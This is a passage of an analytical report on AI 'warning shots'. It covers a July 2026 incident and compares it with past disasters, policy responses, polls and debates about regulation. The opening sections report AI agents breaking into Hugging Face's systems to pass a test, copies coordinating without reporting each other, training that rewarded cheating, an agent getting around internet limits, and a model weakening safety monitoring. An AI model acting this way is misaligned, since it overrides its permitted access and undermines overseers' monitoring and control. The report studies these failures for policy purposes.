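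The attack does provide evidence about how copies of a model behave together. Once one agent had found a way into Hugging Face, participation among the agents on the board rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours. Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents ever used the board, so those that did were not a random sample. Even so, the attack makes safety plans that rely on some copies to restrain the rest look less promising. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to watch Agent-4. None of the 1,200 agents in July reported what the others were doing, but nobody had asked them to, and they had no obvious way to contact a human. OpenAI's dedicated monitoring models did flag the agents' behaviour when the company ran them on the transcripts afterwards.

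The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours, but OpenAI took eight days from the first break-in to notice that something was wrong. The delay did limited damage because the agents were only trying to pass a test and many stopped running after a few days. An AI trying to keep its access could have used the time to make itself much harder to remove. Neither investigation shows that today's agents could survive for long once companies started looking for them. Exame also rightly notes that measuring such failures doesn't produce a probability of catastrophe.

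OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from other agents. This training may remove the cause of the July attack or only its most visible symptoms. OpenAI's October disclosure is a reason to take the second possibility seriously, because the company is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so.

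## What past and recent warnings have led to

The break-in at Hugging Face made AI safer only if people changed something important because of it. Political scientists have studied why some disasters lead to new laws within months, while others get a few weeks of news coverage and change very little.

### Why some disasters change policy

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland examined American responses to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, which he called focusing events. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, and the public hears about it at almost the same time as policymakers. Officials and companies usually know about a problem long before the public does and can play it down, but they lose that advantage after a sudden disaster.

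Birkland found that attention alone was not enough to make Congress debate prevention. Earthquakes led to such debates because seismologists and engineers had formed an organised group that could tell Congress how to reduce the damage. No comparable group of experts existed for hurricanes, and Congress mostly debated relief money.

Having a proposal ready also helps. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and within 18 months Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which settled many of those arguments.

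John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why such moments are brief. He describes problems, proposals and politics as three streams that usually flow separately. Kingdon says a "policy window" opens when a problem becomes urgent while a workable proposal exists and politicians have a reason to act. It closes when people lose interest or believe someone has dealt with the problem. Advocates therefore often write the solution first and wait for a problem to attach it to.

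A warning can also lead to the wrong policy. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, Americans took it as a sign that they were losing a race, and Congress put far more money into science and education. An AI incident that makes a rival look strong could likewise convince a country that it is falling behind and lead it to spend more on AI development.

### Three Mile Island

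On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Nearly all the radioactive material stayed inside the building.

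A presidential commission diagnosed the Three Mile Island accident seven months later, reporting that poor training, confusing controls and a complacent regulator had all contributed. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and operators there had made the same mistake, but their reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that built both reactors then urged it to send out clearer instructions, but it still had not done so when the Three Mile Island accident happened more than a year later.

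The response to the Three Mile Island accident matched the risk fairly well. The regulator required better training, control rooms and emergency plans, and the industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. American utilities had already been ordering only a handful of reactors a year since 1975, as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed, though people often say the accident ended the construction of nuclear plants in the United States. People could make the same mistake with AI in 2026 by crediting a famous accident with a change that had already begun.

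### Chernobyl and the convention on early notification

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, and Moscow announced the accident that evening.

Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect in October 1986. It requires a country whose accident could spread dangerous radiation across a border to tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where. Negotiators drafted the text in under four weeks because the IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on the same subject.

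Working out the cause took much longer. In August 1986, Soviet officials mainly blamed the operators. In 1992, an advisory group to the IAEA put more weight on the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly raise its power when operators inserted them to shut it down. Governments could agree to notify each other of accidents before they understood the cause of this one, because countries need to know about fallout whatever caused it.

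The convention solved the problem of secrecy but did not make another explosion less likely. Governments did not adopt a general treaty on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994. A duty to report AI incidents could similarly be adopted early and be useful, but a report helps only if there is still time to act on it.

### Apollo 1

The fire that killed three astronauts on 27 January 1967 broke out during a launch rehearsal. Investigators blamed a worn wire, leaking coolant, the pure oxygen in the cabin and the flammable materials around the crew. The hatch opened inwards, so the astronauts could not open it until they had vented the cabin, and the vent controls were behind the fire.

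Before the Apollo 1 fire, North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft, had suggested a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen for the cabin and a hatch that opened outwards, but NASA decided against both. After the fire, NASA used a mixture in the cabin for launch, installed a hatch that opened outwards and removed much of the flammable material. It did not fly a crew until October 1968, 21 months after the fire, although it was racing the Soviet Union to the moon, and it still landed people there first.

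On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use this case to argue that people can learn from a failure only if they are already close to success. NASA understood its spacecraft well enough that six of its seven later moon landing attempts succeeded. They also cite American aviation, where thorough crash investigations have helped keep fatal accidents below one in 20 million flight hours. They compare AI developers to alchemists who watch colleagues go mad from a poison but don't know it is mercury.

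The comparison with the alchemists is partly fair. After the July break-in, OpenAI got further than they did by identifying impossible tasks, missing monitors and training that had rewarded cheating. But those findings describe the conditions in which its agents misbehaved, not the specific mechanism that caused the misbehavior. Knowing the conditions is enough to prevent many such incidents, but it gives less assurance about agents in new kinds of settings.

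NASA also had the authority to stop the flights, pay for the redesign and decide when to resume, but no single organisation has that authority over AI.

### COVID-19 and research on dangerous pathogens

Before COVID-19, some biosecurity experts worried that a laboratory accident might start a pandemic. They were especially concerned about gain-of-function research, some of which makes viruses deadlier or easier to catch. Scientists have not established whether the COVID-19 pandemic came from a laboratory.

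Yudkowsky and Soares argue that banning risky laboratory research should not have required proof of how the COVID-19 pandemic began. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021. If there were only a 5% chance that such research was responsible, its expected toll would still be 750,000 deaths. Few laboratories do the most dangerous work, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it has brought almost no benefit, so a ban would have had little downside. Yet in August 2025 they found that such research was continuing around the world with little restriction. They suspect that the argument over the pandemic's origin made a ban harder to achieve by turning laboratory safety into a partisan issue.

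In 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the United States stopped funding some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in 2017. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had a stricter policy. The COVID-19 pandemic contributed to this restriction, but the order came five years after the pandemic began and covered only one country's funding. The much smaller accidents of 2014 had led to a similar restriction within months, probably because everyone agreed about what had gone wrong.

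Governments responded quickly to the part of the pandemic that nobody disputed. They paid for vaccines and had the first ones within a year. A remedy for risky research was also available, but its opponents could always answer that the research might have had nothing to do with the pandemic.

### When governments acted first

Governments sometimes act before a disaster. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In March 1985, governments adopted a convention to protect the ozone layer, two months before British scientists published their discovery of a hole in it over Antarctica.

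The Vienna Convention required little more than research and cooperation. The Montreal Protocol set binding limits on CFCs in 1987, after the ozone hole had alarmed people, so only the earlier steps count as acting on a forecast. Those steps were also cheap, because manufacturers could use other propellants and customers hardly noticed the difference. AI companies have no such substitute for their most capable models, and they have far more money at stake.

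### What already existed in June 2026

Several proposals for governing AI were ready before the Hugging Face break-in. Two of them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, became law in 2025 and require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic had until then mostly asked for transparency and had supported both state laws and a similar bill in Illinois. Now it wanted qualified outsiders to test the most capable models for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under its proposal, a government agency could block a model that failed,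 and developers would have 15 days to report a serious security incident.

Amodei cited Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software as evidence. Anthropic's move from transparency to compulsory testing was therefore a response to what a model could do, and it came a month before the agents' attack.

Congress also had a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the law firm Crowell & Moring dates to June in its summary *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would require audits and incident reports, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". In Kingdon's terms, the proposals were solutions not yet attached to a problem.

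### Company pauses and a withdrawn model

OpenAI was the first to change course. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it stopped more work on its most capable models after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India.

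At the end of September, OpenAI withdrew its planned GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures. It released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, one day later, according to the newsletter thezvi. Within about a week, Sol had weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring during routine coding. By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi.

These are the clearest changes the incidents caused. A company gave up a launch because of how a model behaved in tests, which OpenBrain never does in the race ending of *AI 2027*. But customers had a newer model within about two months, and OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to continue.

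### The employees and Amodei's call to slow down

In early September, researchers resigned from AI companies and publicly explained why. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that several current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone. The protests continued into December, when thezvi discussed an open letter from a former Anthropic employee.

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that the whole industry should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that several members of Congress replied within hours. Ro Khanna wanted a ban on AI that improves itself. Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could always switch its models off. Senator Chris Van Hollen cited OpenAI's repeated containment failures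 and said that GPT-6 Astra should come off the market if OpenAI couldn't guarantee the model's safety.

Amodei's sequel, on 30 November, was more specific. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its five proposals for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks before they train a powerful model or use it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
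- Evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees.
- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
- Companies could make their models more capable only if their safety measures kept up.

The waiting period is the only measure that directly slows the feedback loop in AI research. Suppose a company produces a better model every 180 days and can't start on the next until it is allowed to use the last. A wait of 60 to 90 days would make each round a third to a half longer. Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days, which would make each round about 8% longer. The real effect would be smaller in both cases, because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

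Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 more were due to follow. Amodei denied that a security incident was the reason for the delay. If he is right, the delay was not a direct result of the summer's failures.

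Critics thought the proposals were too weak or doubted that Anthropic meant them. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said nothing in the proposals would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Two researchers at AI Futures Project argued that regulators can't yet tell which models are dangerous, so official approval might only make a risky model look safe.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked much of the essay but pointed to Anthropic's lobbying. The only federal bill the company had promoted was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. That is weaker than Anthropic's own June proposal. Bullock suggested that someone write Amodei's ideas into a strong bill and see whether Anthropic supports it, which would be a fair test.

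### The White House accord

In late September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety with President Trump. They agreed to have internal and external auditors assess their systems. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* notes that the accord specifies no consequences for a company that breaks it.

The accord has some practical value. According to thezvi, it allowed the companies to meet and agree on safety standards, which competitors might otherwise avoid for fear of antitrust cases. By early December, OpenAI had said it would admit at least some outside evaluators. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that the public would be in danger if even one company broke its promises.

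### State laws and proposals in Congress

The only binding American rules aimed specifically at the most capable models were state rules, and they came before the incidents. In November, California responded directly to the failures of OpenAI's agents by suing the company, and the lawsuit could end in a binding order.

Legislative activity on AI in Washington increased sharply in mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care but also override state AI laws. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their own bill.

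Advocates were ready to use the opening. In a letter of 16 September, published by the campaign group ARI (2026), a coalition that included consumer and child-safety organisations told the Senate that the summer's incidents and whistleblowers warranted a strong response. It asked for safety standards set and enforced by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Birkland and Kingdon both stress the importance of such organised groups and prepared proposals.

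The timing suggests that the attack alone did not cause the burst of activity. OpenAI had admitted its role on 21 July, but the activity came eight weeks later, within days of the resignations and Amodei's essay. People may have needed insiders to explain what the attack meant.

Some of the bills address the July failure better than others. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. OpenAI already had that ability in July but didn't know what its agents were doing. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan comes closer to addressing the failure, because it would require developers to promptly report any loss of control over their agents. Other bills would let victims of hacking by an AI agent sue the people who built or operated it, which would give companies a reason to prevent future attacks.

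Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest with their September bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the country had proper regulation. The signs of superintelligence it lists include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to stop it. Existing models already show the first two to some degree, so the ban's reach depends much on whether a system has to meet every criterion.

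The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses from January. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined AI with data centres, and where voters could act directly, they passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. Voters who object to data centres because of noise or higher electricity bills may have no opinion about misalignment.

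According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), more than two dozen House members from both parties then formed an AI safety group. It plans to investigate the causes of AI failures as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than it and would require audits of AI that helps build its successors. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

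Lau and colleagues also describe a scandal at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over security and sales to China. It helped advance several existing bills on chip exports, and leaders of both parties in the House backed adding restrictions to the annual defence bill. The new federal AI rules closest to passing at the end of the year concerned competition with China, and a scandal unrelated to the rogue agents had done the most to advance them.

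Congress had still not passed a general law on the safety of advanced AI. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, found no clear agreement on what such a law should contain. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* had reported in November that Senator John Hickenlooper admitted to a perception "that we haven't done anything".

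| Measure | Force in early December 2026 | Connection with the summer's incidents |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State law | None; both came first |
| California's lawsuit | Binding if the state wins | Direct |
| OpenAI's pauses and withdrawn model | Voluntary | Direct |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary | Partial; Anthropic already wanted compulsory outside testing in June |
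| Anthropic's training delay | Voluntary | None, according to Amodei |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with no penalties | Probable |
| FRONTIER Act | None unless Congress passes it | Partial; the bill came first, but one of its authors was rewriting it in November |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None unless Congress passes it | Probable |

### Whether the incidents built concern or dulled it

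By the autumn, most Americans were worried about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

High concern in October doesn't mean that the incidents caused it. Anadolu's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a Pew survey from June, before the break-in, in which 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, the same share Pew found in 2023. Polls that repeat an earlier question are the best evidence of change. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has one from March, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* has one from 2023.

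| Question | Earlier result | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI could get out of control and endanger humanity (Reuters) | About the same in August 2025 | 62% of voters |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Little different in March 2026 | 53% |
| Liberals concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% |
| Conservatives concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% |

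The first two rows suggest that months of alarming news hardly changed how many people were afraid. They also show no sign of the decline in fear that one might expect from Yudkowsky and Soares's account of repeated warnings. The growth among liberals is large, but it covers three years, and nobody knows how much of it happened after July. If liberals are 30% of adults and nobody else changed their minds, this growth would raise the national figure by less than 6 points.

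Concern may have become stronger without becoming more common. Someone who was vaguely worried in 2025 and now votes on the issue would answer a yes-or-no question about concern the same way both times. The title of another poll, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), suggests this, as does the exit poll. Politicians respond to voters who care enough to change their vote, so stronger concern could matter more than a few extra points in a survey.

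People seem to have connected the incidents with hacking more than with extinction. In October, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would break into secure computers, while 33% saw a high risk that it would wipe out humanity, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. A third of the public may be far more than the scenarios' critics expected, but most Americans did not see a high risk of the extinction that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

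The public's preferred remedy also depended on what pollsters asked. In a mid-September poll, 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same research, puts support for a pause at 45% to 51% in six Western countries. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. Support for rules was much broader, with 86% saying they would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that delayed progress.

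Partisan division could weaken that support. In September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The parties were closer on other questions. Reuters found that 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation, and Senator Ted Cruz, a prominent Republican, said in November that he hoped the two parties could agree on catastrophic risk. If worry about AI instead becomes a sign of party loyalty, later incidents may persuade few people who weren't already worried, as happened with laboratory safety after COVID-19.

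## How warning shots are used in arguments about policy

People who agree about what happened at Hugging Face in July 2026 can still disagree about what governments should do. Some want to wait for a clearer warning, while others think waiting is a mistake. The table lists four common positions.

| Position | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for clear evidence | Restrictions are costly. The evidence of catastrophic danger is still weak. If the danger is real, clear evidence will arrive in time. | Governments should not restrict AI much yet. |
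| Prepare to use a warning | Governments rarely act on forecasts. A warning may come. It will lead to good policy only if someone has a policy ready. | Advocates should write plans now and push for them when a warning comes. |
| Act now | A warning may never come, may come too late or may lead to the wrong response. The existing arguments are strong enough. | Governments should restrict AI now. |
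| Do not hope for disasters | Disasters hurt people. They persuade only those who already understand what they mean. | Advocates should persuade people now, without counting on a disaster. |

### Waiting for clear evidence

Early rules can cover the wrong systems and be hard to undo, so it is often sensible to learn more before regulating. Dario Amodei of Anthropic used to take this view of stricter regulation. He thought much stronger action might eventually be justified, but only with "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". In June 2026, he asked for compulsory testing, and the evidence he cited was Claude Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software, not a disaster.

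A simple formula shows what the case for waiting depends on. Let q be the chance that unrestricted AI would cause a catastrophe, L the loss if it did, and C the cost of restrictions that would prevent it. Let s be the chance that, if the danger is real, clear evidence leads to those restrictions in time. Waiting has a lower expected cost than acting now if

q(1 − s)L + qsC < C

The first term is the expected loss from a catastrophe that no evidence prevented. The second is the expected cost of restricting AI after a warning. Suppose q is 5% and s is 14%, the figure from the earlier illustration with a three-year warning interval. Waiting is better only if the catastrophe would be less than about 23 times as bad as the restrictions. If s is 90%, this limit rises to about 190. If q is 0.1%, the median estimate of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, and s is 14%,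 the limit is about 1,160.

Most people would consider extinction more than 1,160 times as bad as a law on testing, but they might not consider it that much worse than a permanent ban that also meant losing most of AI's benefits. Even a sceptic may therefore have reason to support tests now, provided they would work, and to wait for more evidence before supporting a ban.

People who argue for waiting for clear evidence also need to define it. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, wrote a forum post called *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. A reply to it quotes Gwern, who writes that investigators of industrial accidents nearly always find earlier warnings that people ignored. He asks those who demand a warning shot before they worry about AI why they think they would recognise one. They could answer by saying in advance what would change their minds.

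### Preparing to use a warning

*We might get lucky with AGI warning shots. Let's be ready*, another forum post, accepts that a hostile AI might arrive with no warning. It argues that people should still prepare, because wasting a warning would be a terrible mistake. For example, an official who has already heard the idea of military intervention, even if they found it ridiculous, could accept it much sooner in an emergency.

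The argument for writing policy plans before a warning shot doesn't require a warning shot to be likely. Writing a plan takes little effort, so even a modest chance of using it could justify the work. Kingdon's account of policy windows supports the premise that prepared proposals do better.

In *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, Segerie guesses that there will be between 0 and 10 warning shots and urges people not to waste them. He notes that the sceptics in the 2023 study would be swayed most by a finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but even that would leave their estimate of catastrophe at only 1%. He wonders whether that would be enough for researchers to raise the alarm together. Such a finding might still lead a government to act, but it probably wouldn't settle the argument about extinction.

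Someone who expects a sudden opening may also behave differently beforehand. One reply to Elmore suggests that advocates keep finished proposals in reserve, avoid claims that would damage their credibility today, and build relationships with officials instead of pushing for immediate change. This is good advice if the opening comes, but otherwise the advocates will have held back for nothing.

### Acting before a warning

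*Warning shots for AI existential risk* concludes that governments should not wait for a warning shot, partly because alarming changes can happen too gradually to alarm anyone. An estimated 80,000 American personnel now use the Maven Smart System, military software that helps find targets, after years of gradual expansion. In April 2026, Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines, but the press covers robotic assaults as defence industry news. If police in a wealthy democracy used armed robots to control a crowd, it might cause more outrage, but people might blame the police and the manufacturer instead of the companies developing advanced AI.

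These examples support the premise that a warning may fail, but that premise alone doesn't justify restrictions, because a person who thinks AI is safe also expects no warnings. The case for acting now depends on the direct arguments that misaligned superintelligence is likely and deadly, and sceptics reject those arguments. The examples do show that someone who already accepts them has little reason to wait.

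On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that if a disaster caused by a fairly weak AI does lead to a ban on superintelligence, it will probably be because people were already worried about superintelligence. They therefore see acting now as part of preparing for such a disaster. They also warn that people can treat any alarm, including the book itself, as a reason to leave the problem to someone else.

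MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere if governments decide to. People could support this step before they agree about the danger. MIRI says it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to have this ability.

The plan makes waiting less risky because it would give a government that waits for evidence a way to act on it. It is still likely to be controversial, since governments would have to track chips and enforce limits across borders, and officials could abuse those powers. MIRI itself rates the risk of locking in a bad political order as medium under this plan and high under a government race to superintelligence.

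### Whether leaders need a disaster

In August 2026, the AI researcher David Krueger challenged the assumption that governments will do nothing until many people die. He had seen concern about AI grow for more than 15 years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. He thought job losses might create the political will to stop AI even without a loss of control over it. He also thought most people had not paid attention to the danger or did not understand it, rather than being indifferent to it, and that public statements and less harmful incidents could draw their attention and improve their understanding.

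Krueger mainly argues that people compare AI with the wrong kinds of danger. Politicians could usually safely wait for a disaster before acting, because it was unlikely to kill them. He says a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them, and there might be no smaller disaster first. He expects that once leaders understand this, they will treat AI as they would a possible war with a rival power.

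He considers nuclear weapons perhaps the best comparison, because governments grasped their power before anyone had detonated one. Leaders acted on that forecast, but they did so by racing to build the bomb. After the war, when both had seen Hiroshima, the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test came only in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders who fear for their own lives may act early, but they may decide the safest course is to get superintelligence before their rivals do.

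One reader objected that most people's beliefs are emotional and change after a vivid event, seldom because of history or abstract predictions. Sputnik fits this view. According to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, most Americans were vaguely aware of the Soviet atom bomb, hydrogen bomb and missile test, but none of these had made a deep impression. When Sputnik appeared overhead, it frightened the public, although an American admiral dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch".

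Still, a few officials can make policy before the public feels anything. The objection is stronger against measures that need broad support for many years, such as an international halt, than against a rule an agency can adopt by itself.

### Whether a story can replace the event

The same reader suggested that a warning has to be vivid but doesn't have to be real. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* and the story of Sable might have the effect of a disaster without the deaths, and a video game or *Slaughterbots*, a short film about tiny killer drones, might do the same.

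Tetlock's experiment with scenarios suggests that stories can change beliefs. They did so even when the outcomes they described could not all occur, so the technique works for false stories as well as true ones. A company could tell an equally vivid story in which a pause in AI development lets China win or delays a cure for cancer.

The best-known precedent is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which about 100 million Americans watched. President Reagan saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. Four years later, he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. The film may have influenced him, but so did much else in those four years, including a new Soviet leader who wanted a deal.

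There is little sign that AI scenarios have changed mass opinion. The share of American voters who thought AI could endanger humanity was about the same in August 2025 and autumn 2026, although Yudkowsky and Soares's book and *AI 2040* came out in between. These polls can't rule out an effect on a few influential readers. A better test would be to give some officials a scenario and others an account of a real incident, then compare what each group did months later.

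Elmore worries that people who take one scenario for a prediction, or for the whole of the risk, may fail to recognise a danger that takes another form. She would teach the general reasons advanced AI is dangerous and use scenarios only to illustrate them. Readers' attention to the year in *AI 2027*'s title suggests that she is right to worry.

### Hoping for disasters

Elmore mainly objects to people on her own side who tell her that "we just have to hope for warning shots". She finds this callous and thinks it is bad strategy.

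In one scenario, an AI that runs intensive care machines decides that its patients would be better off dead. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One report blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people argue about whether the patients should have been kept alive anyway. The next case causes less alarm because it sounds familiar.

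For Elmore, an event works as a warning when a person already knew it would be a sign of danger, recognises it quickly, and can see from it what to do next. ChatGPT was such a warning for her, because she knew that an AI learning language without hand-written rules would remove many of the obstacles she had expected on the way to superintelligence. Within months of first using ChatGPT, she had left her job and started campaigning.

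The Exxon Valdez spill supports her claim about preparation, since Congress had argued about liability for years beforehand. Three Mile Island suggests that the public doesn't always need to be prepared. Most Americans knew little about reactor valves, but engineers and regulators understood enough to improve training and controls after the accident. Preparing a few hundred experts may be enough for a technical rule, but a halt to AI development would need much wider understanding.

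Someone who hopes for a small disaster may put less effort into preventing it, although the hope does no harm by itself.

### The Climb to Armageddon argument

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne ask whether preventing small failures could make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop the fall. Giving it to her would be wrong, because a fall now would break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her.

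Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. **Certain failure.** A safety failure will happen. Cappelen and colleagues define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison.** With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
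4. **Common decency.** We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues set out an argument that we should not provide certain safety measures. They present it as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false. They exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which do not make the instruments more dangerous over time.

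Suppose a failure in year 1 would kill 20,000 people and the toll doubles every year. A measure that delays the first failure to year 5 raises the toll to 320,000. The measure would need about a 94% chance of preventing failure altogether for the expected toll to fall below 20,000.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss three kinds of reply:

| Reply | Premise it denies, according to the paper | Their answer |
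|---|---|---|
| Optimism: safety will improve faster than the danger grows | Certain failure | Safety depends on fallible people and devices, and near-perfection gets ever harder to reach |
| Mitigation: people can limit the damage when AI fails | Getting worse | Limiting damage depends on the same fallible people, and undoing harm is harder than causing it |
| Holism: the overall outcome matters more than the first failure | Comparison | It depends on the kind of holism |

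An optimist might add that more powerful AI will also be better at safety. Cappelen and colleagues reply that even if safety kept pace with the power to do harm, that power would sometimes get ahead by chance, and lapses would be deadlier the later they came. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger.

Holists can argue that people learn from failures, that AI's benefits outweigh the harm, or that catastrophe is coming anyway, so people should prevent whatever earlier harm they can. The paper illustrates the last argument with a terrorist who will attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, where only the village can be saved. Saving the village is clearly right, even though the first successful attack will then be larger.

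The premise denied in this example seems to be different from the one in the table. A holist can accept the comparison premise, that safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful, and still deny that a later first failure makes the world worse overall. With the numbers above, if AI development continued regardless and a failure happened every year, the measure would reduce the total toll by the end of year 5 from 620,000 to 320,000.

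The argument against safety measures therefore works only if an early failure prevents later ones, as a fall ends a climb. AI development may continue after an accident, so allowing a small failure helps only if it is a successful warning shot, and past warnings give little reason to count on that. Cappelen and colleagues raise the possibility that destroying the village would lead the town to protect itself, but they accept that this makes the choice more complicated.

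Someone who shares Elmore's moral objection could instead reject the common decency premise and say that it is wrong to leave people unprotected so that others will learn from their deaths. Cappelen and colleagues call this response "a bit desperate". Stopping AI development is another way to deny that failure is certain, just as a climber who comes down avoids the fall and no longer needs chalk. But *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) suggests that the public may support a ban only after a serious accident, as happened with nuclear power.

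### Reporting rules and thresholds

Agreeing beforehand on what counts as an incident makes it harder to explain one away. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that companies write a "national security case" before they release a frontier model, which is a structured argument that the model does not pose certain extreme risks. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if it hurts nobody.

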